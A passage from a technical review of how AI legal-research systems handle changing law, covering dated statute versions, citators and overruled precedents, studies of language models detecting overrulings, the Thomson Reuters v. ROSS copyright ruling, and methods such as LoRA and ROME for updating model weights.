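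Valid time may need two dates, because a law can enter into force before it applies. The European Legislation Identifier has a separate field for each date. Germany's higher cap on auditors' liability, for example, was in force by March 2022 but did not apply to audits of the 2021 accounts. If an auditor made a mistake in such an audit that month, a filter on entry into force would select the wrong cap. A filter on the date of application can select the right one if it uses the start of the audited financial year.

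### What a date filter cannot settle

People often ask legal questions without giving a date. When they do, Fan and colleagues' date extractor returns an empty list, so the filter has no date to use. Nam and colleagues instead use the date the question was asked. This is a sensible default for a tenant who received notice last week, but a poor one for a company suing over an audit from six years ago. If the relevant provision has changed, a system could ask when the events happened or explain how the answer differs between versions. FiscalQA Pro does not test these options, because all its questions specify the time.

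Retroactive amendments cause a different problem. If a parliament passes an act in 2026 that changes a tax rule for 2024, a database may list the new wording as in force from 2026, and a search for the law of 2024 will miss it. A database with two time axes solves this by storing both the date the rule takes effect, 2024, and the date it was recorded, 2026. The old record remains for anyone who needs to know what the law appeared to be in 2024.

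The same method works for a cancelled change, such as the British cut to 8% for self-employed people that Parliament later treated as never having had effect. Editors can end the record's transaction time and still keep the record. But the database only stores what its editors have decided, so it cannot determine whether a constitution permits a retroactive change or whether a defendant is entitled to a milder law.

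Court rulings can also change what a provision means without changing a word of it. Article 5, item LVII of Brazil's constitution protects the presumption of innocence, and its text has stayed the same since 1988. De Martim traces the answers that binding rulings have given on whether a convicted defendant can go to prison after an appeal court's decision, while further appeals are still possible:

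| Year of ruling | Prison before the final judgment? |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Yes |
| 2009 | No |
| 2016 | Yes |
| 2019 | No |

In 2024 the Supreme Court added an exception that allows immediate imprisonment after a jury's verdict. A date-filtered search would return the same, correct text for 2010, 2017 and 2020, although the answer in 2017 was the opposite of the answer in the other two years. LegalSearch-R1 has the same gap because its statute collection contains no case law and the model must search the web for rulings.

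De Martim proposes entering binding rulings in the graph as events, just like amendments. Someone would still have to decide which rulings bind other courts, whether they apply to past events, and what to do when two chambers of a court disagree. A later ruling may also contradict an earlier one without mentioning it. De Martim argues that a program should flag such conflicts for a lawyer rather than infer that the earlier ruling has lost its authority.

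## Citators and whether a precedent still stands

An overruled opinion stays in the law reports unchanged, so American lawyers use a citator to find out whether a precedent still stands. AI systems that retrieve case law need the same information. Ed Walters, an executive at the legal research company vLex, warns in LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) that a retrieval tool without a citator could write research memos based on overturned law.

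### How a citator works

A citator starts with a list of every later decision that cites the case. Compiling the list is difficult because judges may refer to *Miranda v. Arizona* by its full name and page number, as "Miranda", or just as "id.", meaning the authority cited last. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes how the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs the free case law site CourtListener, finds these references with its own program, Eyecite. The project gives a language model the six sentences before and after each reference. It also tells the model whether they come from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, since a dissenting judge may accuse the majority of abandoning a precedent that the majority claims to follow.

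Editors or software then classify each treatment. vLex's citator, Cert, uses five types:

| Type | What the later court did | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Followed the case | Applied, affirmed, approved, followed, relied upon |
| Neutral | Mentioned it without judging its value | Cited, considered, referred to |
| Caution | Declined to apply it | Distinguished, not applied, not followed |
| Negative | Found that it was no longer good law | Disapproved, overruled, reversed |
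| Unclassified | Editors have not yet classified the treatment | None |

A court distinguishes a precedent when it finds the facts of its case too different for the earlier rule to apply. The precedent remains good law, but a lawyer with similar facts needs to know about the later case. LawSites reports that vLex's software could classify only about 60% of relationships between cases with enough confidence. Editors in Virginia spent two years reviewing more than 700,000 references one by one.

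A citator must also trace appeals. An appeal court may reverse a judgment and a higher court may then reinstate it, so a program that stops at the first appeal can report the wrong status. Stays and pending appeals complicate this further. If decision B overturned decision A, an earlier tool called Bad Law Bot registered this only when a later decision C cited A and noted that it had been overturned. According to Walters, most overturned cases are never cited this way.

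Finally, the service attaches a signal to the case, usually a coloured flag or symbol. The best-known citators are Shepard's and KeyCite. Shepard's began in print and belongs to LexisNexis. KeyCite, which Emory Libraries date to 1997, is part of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Bloomberg Law has a third, BCite. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, explains that Shepard's chooses its descriptions from a fixed, ranked vocabulary, while KeyCite draws them from the language of the later opinions.

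### When one flag is not enough

A single flag cannot show which parts of *Davis v. Beason* (1890) still stand. In that case, the US Supreme Court upheld an Idaho Territory law, aimed at the Mormon church, that denied the vote to polygamists, people who encouraged polygamy and members of organisations that encouraged it. In *Romer v. Evans* (1996), the Court considered parts of the decision separately. It said that *Davis* was no longer good law to the extent that it allowed a state to deny people the vote for advocating a practice. It thought that denying people the vote because they belonged to a group would very probably fail constitutional review. But it accepted that a state may deny the vote to a convicted felon.

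A red flag on *Davis* would mislead lawyers researching felons' voting rights, and a green flag would mislead those researching political speech. UMKC School of Law's *Introduction to Online Legal Research (Westlaw and Lexis)* notes that *Romer* never precisely states that it overrules *Davis*. The guide adds that *Davis* may have had no practical authority for many years before 1996 without Shepard's ever recording it as overruled.

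The right signal also depends on which court will hear the dispute. Suppose a state's highest court decides that its own constitution protects felons' right to vote, and declines to follow *Davis*. A citator would record this as negative treatment, and lower courts in that state would have to follow the new ruling. Federal courts would still have to follow *Davis* on what the US Constitution allows.

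A statute can make a case irrelevant without any court mentioning the case. *Davis* still allows states to deny the vote to people with felony convictions, but since July 2019 Nevada has restored their vote when they leave prison. A model that relied on *Davis* alone to answer a former prisoner in Nevada would get the law wrong, and a flag based only on later judgments would not reveal the mistake.

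Vanderbilt Library tells researchers to read the negative decisions, because the criticism may concern a different issue from theirs. An AI system could do something similar if the citator supplied the passage that criticises the case, the court that wrote it and the holding it concerns. If the citator supplies only a colour, the system cannot tell which part of *Davis* it can use.

### Errors in the commercial citators

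The law librarian Paul Hellyer published the best-known comparison of the three main citators in 2018. He collected 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had labelled the later case as treating the earlier one negatively, then read the opinions to see which labels were right. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds.

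LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of the study, reports that all three citators agreed the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, or 15%. The sample makes disagreement look more common than it is in ordinary use, because it leaves out the many citations that all three treated as harmless. It also leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed, so the true error rates could be higher.

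Some of the errors were serious. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator described at least one of these overrulings as something milder, and one did so for three of the four. Such mistakes can also spread to the labels on other cases. Hellyer found more problems in how editors read the opinions than in how they collected citations, so a more complete database would not have prevented most of the problems.

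These figures are now eight years old, and most newer comparisons come from companies selling citators. LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* reports that Shepard's provided more analysis for a fifth consecutive year, but the study didn't measure how much of that analysis was correct. In September 2026 the software company Filevine launched an AI-based citator. Its chief executive says it performs at least as well as Shepard's and KeyCite (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*). Legora, a Swedish legal AI company, still sees a need for people and is hiring a team of attorney-editors to improve its case citations, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

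### Language models as citators

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used Hellyer's corrected labels to test whether language models could do the editors' work. They removed pairs on which experts might reasonably disagree and kept the 239 for which CourtListener had the later opinion. Four models read the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case and chose a label. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad categories, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with narrower labels such as "criticised" and "questioned", at 67.7%.

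The first score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right on 156 of the 239 pairs, or 65%. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 pairs involving a precedent that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. It cleared only five of the ten cases that commercial citators had wrongly marked as negative.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested a task that should be easier. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case had explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later case, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and asked three questions. The first was which case or cases it overruled. For the second, they named the earlier case and asked whether the later one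 had overruled it. For the third, they reversed the two and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |
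| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low on the second question mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. For a citator, a wrong denial is much worse, because an editor can review an "unknown" but has no reason to look at a case marked as safe.

Some answers to the first question were chronologically impossible. When asked what *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided in 1925. The correct answer was an 1896 decision. Zhang and colleagues contrast such errors with the high scores on the reversed question, and conclude that models understand the order of cases in simple settings but not in complex ones. The high scores are weak evidence that models understand the order in simple settings, because the correct answer to the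 reversed question was always "false", so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100%. A few lines of code that compare the dates would catch every chronologically impossible answer.

Both models did worse on older cases, GPT-5 more clearly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of the decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882. For Gemini the figures were 75%, 72% and 65%. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini 11. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained mainly on modern texts have trouble with old legal language and citation styles. A citator for American law has to cover older opinions because some nineteenth-century precedents, including part of *Davis*, are still in force.

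None of these pairs contained a later case that left the earlier one intact, so the test could not measure false alarms. The Free Law Project's first experiment could measure them, since Gao reports that it mixed 149 overruled Supreme Court opinions with others to make about 1,000 records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings while keeping a combined score for completeness and correctness above 80%. Its precision, the share of its "overruled" labels that were right, must then have been between about two-thirds and 80%.

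A full citator would need a much lower rate of false alarms than this, because overrulings are rare. Let *p* be the share of citations that overrule the earlier case, *r* the share of those that the model finds, and *f* the share of harmless citations that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If Claude's precision was 75% in the test, with *r* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.15, *f* was about 0.05. If only one citation in 1,000 in a complete collection is an overruling, fewer than 2% of the model's flags would be correct at the same *r* and *f*. Even if *f* fell to 0.001, slightly more than half of the flags would still be wrong. A citator could reduce the problem by sending the model only passages with suspicious wording, or by having editors check the model's flags. Filtering by wording would miss cases where a court abandons a precedent without saying so.

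All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones would probably do better. But because overrulings are rare, accuracy on a balanced test will still be a poor guide to how well a citator works in practice. Paxton AI, for example, reported that its citator, which used no human editors, was 94% accurate on 2,400 examples when it launched in 2024. Demir and Canbaz note that the task in the Stanford dataset it used is only to decide whether a single sentence shows an overruling, without the surrounding case.

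### How often models cite bad precedents

Stronger models now rarely invent cases, so citing a real case that has lost its authority is becoming a more important risk. This error is also harder to notice, because anyone who looks up the case will find a genuine opinion. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI, which now has more than 2,000 entries, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Pfefferkorn notes that the database also includes cases in which a filing relied on overturned authority.

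In 2026 Eric Swidey of Third Wave Systems tried to measure how often AI models cite cases that later opinions have treated negatively. Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered the same legal questions and produced 805 citations. Swidey found 441 of them in CourtListener's database. Models from two different developers then read later opinions that cited those cases and looked for negative treatment. They found it for 30 of the 441 citations, or 6.8%, and disagreed about another 17.

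The four models' rates of negative treatment ranged from 5.8% to 7.9%. Grok-3 invented no cases but had the highest rate, and Swidey reports that models which invented fewer cases tended to cite more with negative treatment. The numbers are too small to support that pattern, because if each model supplied about 110 of the confirmed citations, the best and worst models differ by only two or three cases. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model that Swidey tested separately, had a rate of 6.1%, so there is little sign that capability alone removes the problem.

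The overall figure is also uncertain. It rests on 30 cases out of 441, which gives a statistical range of about 5% to 9.5%, and if all 17 disputed citations were bad, the rate would be 10.7%. The figure covers only citations that CourtListener could confirm, and its collection has gaps. Demir and Canbaz could retrieve only 239 of the 329 later opinions they looked for.

The larger doubt is about the automated classification. Swidey checked the method on 64 Supreme Court cases known to be overruled. The first stage caught 62, and the full procedure confirmed or flagged all 64. This shows that the method rarely misses a well-known overruling, but not how often it wrongly flags a sound case. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the sound citations, about 20 of the 30 findings would be false. Requiring two models to agree should lower that risk, but both may misread the same passage.

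Swidey's "dead law" category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes cases that courts have "otherwise negatively treated" as well as those they have overruled, abrogated or vacated. A model might cite such a case for a holding that survives, as *Davis*'s holding on felons does, or mention it as history. Lawyers must check all citations anyway, and the 6.8% is best read as the share of real ones they would need to examine closely, not as the share that were wrong.

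*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, found that commercial tools that search a publisher's database sometimes relied on overruled cases, even though the tools' owners also run citators. In one example, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, and LexisNexis's own citator, Shepard's, could have supplied that information. A citator therefore helps only if the software checks it before the model writes its answer.

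The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. These rates cover false statements and unsupported citations of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how the tools handle overruled cases. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

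The products have changed a great deal since the study. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it outdated and criticises people who still cite it against current tools. The study's percentages should not be applied to products of late 2026, but vendors' claims are no substitute for a new independent test. Such a test would need to count overruled authorities separately from invented ones.

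### Who controls the treatment data

Judicial opinions are in the public domain in the United States, but publishers usually own their editors' judgments about them. Emory Libraries explain that free research sites often lack a citator for this reason, although Google Scholar lists the later cases that cite a decision. Walters described the citator as one of the few things that kept customers paying for Westlaw or Lexis instead of a cheaper service.

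The Free Law Project is trying to build an open alternative. According to its *CourtListener Librarian Guide*, CourtListener already lets users list every opinion that cites a case, filter the list by court and date, and get an alert when a new citation appears. Users still have to read those opinions to find out whether they follow the case or reject it. The project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) describes more than 80 volunteers, including law librarians, lawyers and court clerks, who are labelling cases for a benchmark. The project planned to launch an AI citator in 2026, and Gao promised to make it open source.

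In the meantime, AI systems can use the existing links. In September, *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026) announced a plug-in that connects ChatGPT to CourtListener's opinions and citation networks. A model with this tool can read the later cases, but it still has to make the same judgments that the models in these tests often got wrong.

An open citator also needs a complete set of opinions, because it may miss an overruling decision that is not in its collection. CourtListener's historical collection from Harvard ends in 2018. To fill the gap, Free Law Project is scanning newer printed volumes and using a program to remove the publishers' additions (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). The opinions are free to copy, but publishers sometimes claim copyright in the additions.

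A federal appeals court has now ruled on one kind of addition, Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a case. ROSS Intelligence, a rival start-up, wanted to train a search engine to match legal questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it and based many of the questions on the headnotes. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, stressed that ROSS had used the material for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

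Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling is narrower than that description suggests. It covers 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes on which Thomson Reuters had sued, and ABA Journal reports that the trial judge left the rest for trial. ROSS's system did not generate text. KeyCite's flags were not in dispute, and the court did not decide whether Westlaw's system for classifying legal topics was original, because ROSS had not argued the point.

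The ruling does not prevent anyone from building a citator from the opinions themselves. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in them, and ROSS already had about ten million. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from those opinions without copying Westlaw. A developer who uses a model to determine from later opinions whether a precedent still stands is taking roughly that approach.

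Training a rival citator on KeyCite's labels would be much riskier, because the purpose and the competition would closely resemble those in ROSS's case. The developer could argue that "overruled by" is a statement of fact, and American copyright law does not protect facts. But the publisher could reply that its editors used some creativity in choosing and arranging thousands of such labels, and a subscription contract may forbid the copying anyway. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection would be even stronger for a two-word label than for a headnote. The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so courts elsewhere may rule differently.

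Access to the opinions can also depend on contracts. ROSS shut down in 2021 and now appears to be trying to return. Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reports that the legal software company Clio has sued to avoid having to resume supplying ROSS with case law.

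## Changing what the model has learned

Retrieval and citators supply the law when someone asks a question and don't change the model's weights. A developer can instead train a new rule into the weights, so the model can state it without looking anything up. In the tenancy example, the developer would want the model to answer "text form" as readily as it once answered "in writing".

### Ways to change the weights

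Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new texts and can adjust every weight. Continual training repeats this as new texts arrive. Both take a lot of computing power for a large model and can damage what it has already learned.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computation than retraining all of a model's weights, which are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* and learns a correction to it, the product of two much smaller matrices *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the correction needs only 131,072. Developers can also insert small extra layers, called adapters, between the model's frozen layers and train only the adapters.

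*Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measures forgetting as the average drop from a model's best earlier score on each old task. If a model scored 80% on tenancy questions and 65% after further training on tax law, its forgetting on that task is 15 percentage points. The usual remedies are replay, which mixes older texts into the new training data, and regularisation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

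Model editing limits the change more than LoRA does. It calculates an adjustment to selected weights that is meant to replace one fact and leave everything else alone.

### How ROME replaces a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, recalls facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the model's representation of the name "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering "Seattle", and then restored its original internal values one at a time. Restoring values in the middle layers at the end of the name did the most to recover the answer, apart from restoring values just before the answer.

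Meng and colleagues therefore treat one matrix in a middle layer as a memory of keys and values. The key *k* is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value *v* is a list that leads the model to a fact about it. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the value, so *Wk* ≈ *v*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key for its name, searches for a value that makes "Paris" the likely answer, and replaces *W* with

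*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

Λ = (*v*<sub>new</sub> − *Wk*<sub>new</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)

Here *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally meets, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying *W*<sub>new</sub> by *k*<sub>new</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>new</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output moves by a fraction *s* of the same correction:

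*s* = ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)

For an unrelated subject, *s* is close to zero, so the change leaves its facts intact. The change does partly affect subjects with similar keys.

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and say that it is not a practical method for large-scale training. They tested it on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 invented facts. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of rephrased questions. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model taught that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark does not also learn that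 Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

### Why a statute is a poor fit

ROME could probably teach a model to complete "An objection under section 574b must be in" with "text form". But the tenant's question is about an email, a landlord and a missing signature, and doesn't mention section 574b, so the key that the edit changed may play no part in the answer. The model must also conclude that the objection is valid, while still requiring written form for the notice of termination under section 568. The names of neighbouring sections are almost identical, so their keys are probably similar, and an edit to one may also affect another.

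Legal rules are also long. The articles of China's Criminal Law average 136 Chinese characters, while the new answers in Meng and colleagues' dataset average fewer than seven characters. The articles also often contain conditions and exceptions that the model has to learn together. *AnyEdit* (2025) reports that existing editing methods get worse as the text grows longer, and proposes editing a long passage in chunks. Editing in chunks helps the model learn the wording, but doesn't by itself teach it which cases the rule applies to.

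Case law suits model editing even less well, because courts often change a rule gradually by reinterpreting it. Santosh and Vuong (2025) point out in *LexTempus* that editing a model first requires someone to identify which part of its old knowledge is wrong.

### What LeKUBE found in 2024

*LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on law. Annotators from Chinese law schools invented amendments to 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. For each amendment, they wrote a scenario-based multiple-choice question whose correct answer the amendment changed. The researchers then updated four models with 6 to 13 billion weights, two of them built for Chinese law.

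After full fine-tuning, three of the four models could recite 77% to 94% of the amended articles word for word, but their answers to the scenario questions hardly changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | ChatLaw | LegalAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 42 | 42 | 27 | 37 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| LoRA | 42 | 41 | 27 | 35 |
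| Self-Edit | 47 | 33 | 37 | 38 |
| ROME | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Word-matching search | 45 | 41 | 23 | 35 |
| Right article in the prompt | 64 | 49 | 45 | 44 |

After full fine-tuning, Baichuan2 answered four more of the 180 questions correctly. The training had taught the models to produce an article's text from its number, but not the reverse. When the researchers gave them the text and asked for the number, the fine-tuned models did about as well as before fine-tuning or worse.

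Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about each amendment, then trains it on them. It was the only training method that clearly helped any model with the scenarios, but it made ChatGLM3 worse. It also left Baichuan2 barely able to follow instructions. When asked which article a text came from, the model named any article in only 2% of its answers.

ROME severely damaged three models, partly because so many edits accumulated. When Wang and colleagues applied each chapter's amendments to a fresh copy of the model, Baichuan2 scored 36% and LegalAID 30%. When they applied all 180 edits to a single copy, both models scored zero. This was a harsh test for ROME because the researchers kept the default settings and used it to insert whole articles.

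Giving the model the right article worked best on the scenarios and on naming an article from its text, but fine-tuning worked better for recitation. Using a search to find the article hardly helped with the scenarios. The search covered 110,750 documents, including the old and new versions of each article, and may have given the models the wrong one. Even with the right article, the models answered only 44% to 64% of the scenarios correctly, so the scores also reflect the weak legal reasoning of small models from that period.

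### Editors that survive thousands of changes

Work since 2024 explains much of the damage that ROME did. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), repeated edits gradually distort the dominant patterns in a model's weight matrices, and the model's general abilities depend on those patterns.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, calculated an upper limit on how far the weights can drift after *t* edits. The limit grows in proportion to *t* if each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of *t* if each edit tries to protect them. Their own method keeps running totals from all past edits and works out the change that making them all at once would have produced. With this method, the limit stays constant however many edits follow.

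In tests on Llama 3 8B, two established editing methods failed after about 2,000 single edits, while the new method still worked after 10,000. On Qwen3-8B, the edited model then gave the new answer to 91% of the edited questions in each of two datasets, but to only 49% of rephrased questions in one and 85% in the other. It kept its original answers to 9% and 37% of unrelated questions, respectively, though those scores may be low partly because the model had never learned some of the facts.

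Other methods also withstand more edits than ROME did. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *SCAN* that a model kept its scores on general tests after 3,000 edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) stores up to 15,000 edits in a separate memory module. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that the longest-lasting recent editing methods all rescale each change using running statistics from earlier ones, and that they collapse immediately without this step.

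Collapse after 180 edits is therefore no longer typical of model editing. These tests mostly use short facts about separate subjects, but a single article of a legal code may contain ten rules. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for several edits to the same subject scored 67% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 consecutive edits and 59% after 40. Standard tests can also overstate how well an editing method works. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) graded answers under conditions closer to real use, ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 96% to 59%, with only one edit per model.

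The closest legal test, *AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025), is discouraging. It tried ten editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using scenarios that break Singapore's rules, such as a commuter discreetly eating a sandwich on a train. Most of the methods badly damaged the model. WISE scored best, probably because the edited model answered "Yes" whenever it was asked about a violation. Training the models to prefer correct verdicts worked much better. However, the scenarios were meant to contain violations, so a model that had merely become more inclined to report them would also have scored better.

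### Reciting a rule and applying it

LeKUBE's other main finding, that models learn to recite a rule without applying it, has held up better. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has properly learned this should be able to say how to turn solid Zorvathine into liquid.

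One version of the experiment repeated each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Right after learning a fact by repetition, models often stated it without answering the question, which produced a gap of 26 to 28 percentage points between lenient and strict grading. Varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. After training on all 20 facts, models correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if trained by repetition and 46% if trained on varied examples.

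This probably explains much of the results in LeKUBE, where fine-tuning used a single format, a request to recite an article followed by its text. A developer who wants a model to apply an amendment should train it on many different cases whose outcomes depend on the amendment.

Still, the model forgot more than half of 20 facts, so it is far from able to learn a year's legislation this way. Its average score on a short general test also fell from 81% to 62%. When the prompt included the relevant fact, the original model answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading.

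O'Neill and colleagues also found that accuracy on an earlier fact depended more on how they trained later facts than on how they trained the earlier one. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised that accuracy by about 38 points, while using varied examples for the earlier fact made no clear difference. A model could therefore lose a well-taught amendment if the next ten are taught without varied examples.

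The model eventually could not answer any question about some facts trained by repetition, though traces of them remained. A statement of such a fact typically kept 69% of the probability increase it had gained from training. In 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a later fact. A legal model with the same weakness might answer a question about one tax allowance with the figure from the latest amendment to another.

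Continual training on ordinary text also works poorly when there is little material, and a new act may be only a few pages long. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that standard training on a small collection is ineffective, so it generates a larger, varied set of texts from the collection and trains on those. *SPA* (2026) also trains on generated text. Scores on general tests fell when it used its larger dataset, though by less than with rival methods, and the researchers had deliberately left out replay. In law, someone would also have to check the generated explanations, because the model would be trained on any mistakes in them.

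### Keeping older law in the model

In two projects, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tried to add newer legal material without losing the older. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained small models to sort British and EU legislation by topic and to identify the rights at issue in human rights cases. They presented the documents in date order, one period at a time, instead of shuffling them.

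Training in date order, without other methods, improved results on a fixed test set of later documents in three of six tasks. In the other three, the models adapted too closely to the latest period. Replay, LoRA and adapters reduced this problem. On one set of EU laws, for example, a score that weights all topics equally was 67.7 with shuffled training, 66.3 with date order and 68.3 with date order plus replay.

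LexTempus keeps the original model frozen and trains an adapter on European judgments in date order. When the model's predictions of new text become unusually poor, LexTempus freezes the current adapter and starts another. To process a new passage, it blends all the adapters, giving more weight to those trained on similar text. On human rights judgments, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 2.46, compared with 3.22 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.45 for the best replay method, which retrains on old documents alongside new ones. Unlike replay, LexTempus doesn't need to store old documents, and it trains under 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Santosh and Vuong add that replay can reinforce precedents that courts have since abandoned.

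Neither system can reliably identify what the law was on a given date. Santosh and colleagues tested only on later documents, because they saw limited practical need to perform well on past ones. LexTempus chooses adapters by text similarity, so a question about the law of 2009 may draw mostly on an adapter from 2020.

A developer could train an adapter for each period and select the adapter by date. But provisions change on different days, so every amendment would start a new period for some part of the law. A case that combines old substantive law with current procedure would also need two adapters at once.

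### Cost, delay and undoing an update

Wang and colleagues timed the updates to Baichuan2. Full fine-tuning took 30 minutes on two graphics processors and LoRA took 15. ROME took 57 minutes on four, so it used almost four times as much computing as full fine-tuning. Search needed no training, but it increased the time to answer the scenario questions from two minutes to between four and 15, depending on the search method. Once the weights are updated, answering each question takes no extra computing, which matters for a heavily used service.

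Training time is only part of the delay, because someone must also write the examples beforehand and check afterwards that the model hasn't lost knowledge of unrelated law. The wording of a new rule usually has to come from the same consolidated texts that a retrieval system searches, so training can't make the rule available sooner than retrieval can.

| Method | Work for each amendment | Tracing an answer | Undoing one amendment |
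|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Write examples, train, retest | No direct link to a source | Restore an older copy and repeat later updates |
| Separate adapter | The same, with less computing | At best to the adapter | Remove the adapter and all else it learned |
| Model editing | Calculate the edits, retest | To a log of edits, if the developer keeps one | Subtract the stored change, then retest |
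| Retrieval | Add a dated text | To the version supplied | Correct the record |

The last column matters most when a court strikes down an amendment. Suppose a developer trained one adapter on every change to German law in January 2025, and a court later annuls one of those changes. Removing the adapter would also remove the valid changes, so the developer would have to retrain it without the annulled change.

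Editing looks better on this point, because a developer who has stored a ROME update can subtract it. But later edits may depend on that update, since ROME calculated them from weights that already included it. The running totals in the 2026 method of Liu, Liu and colleagues are sums with one term for each edit, so in principle a developer could delete a term and recalculate. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a ROME edit leaves a pattern that can help identify the altered layer. A developer could use this pattern to help find an undocumented change, but not to determine which act of parliament justified it.

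### Why old law has to stay

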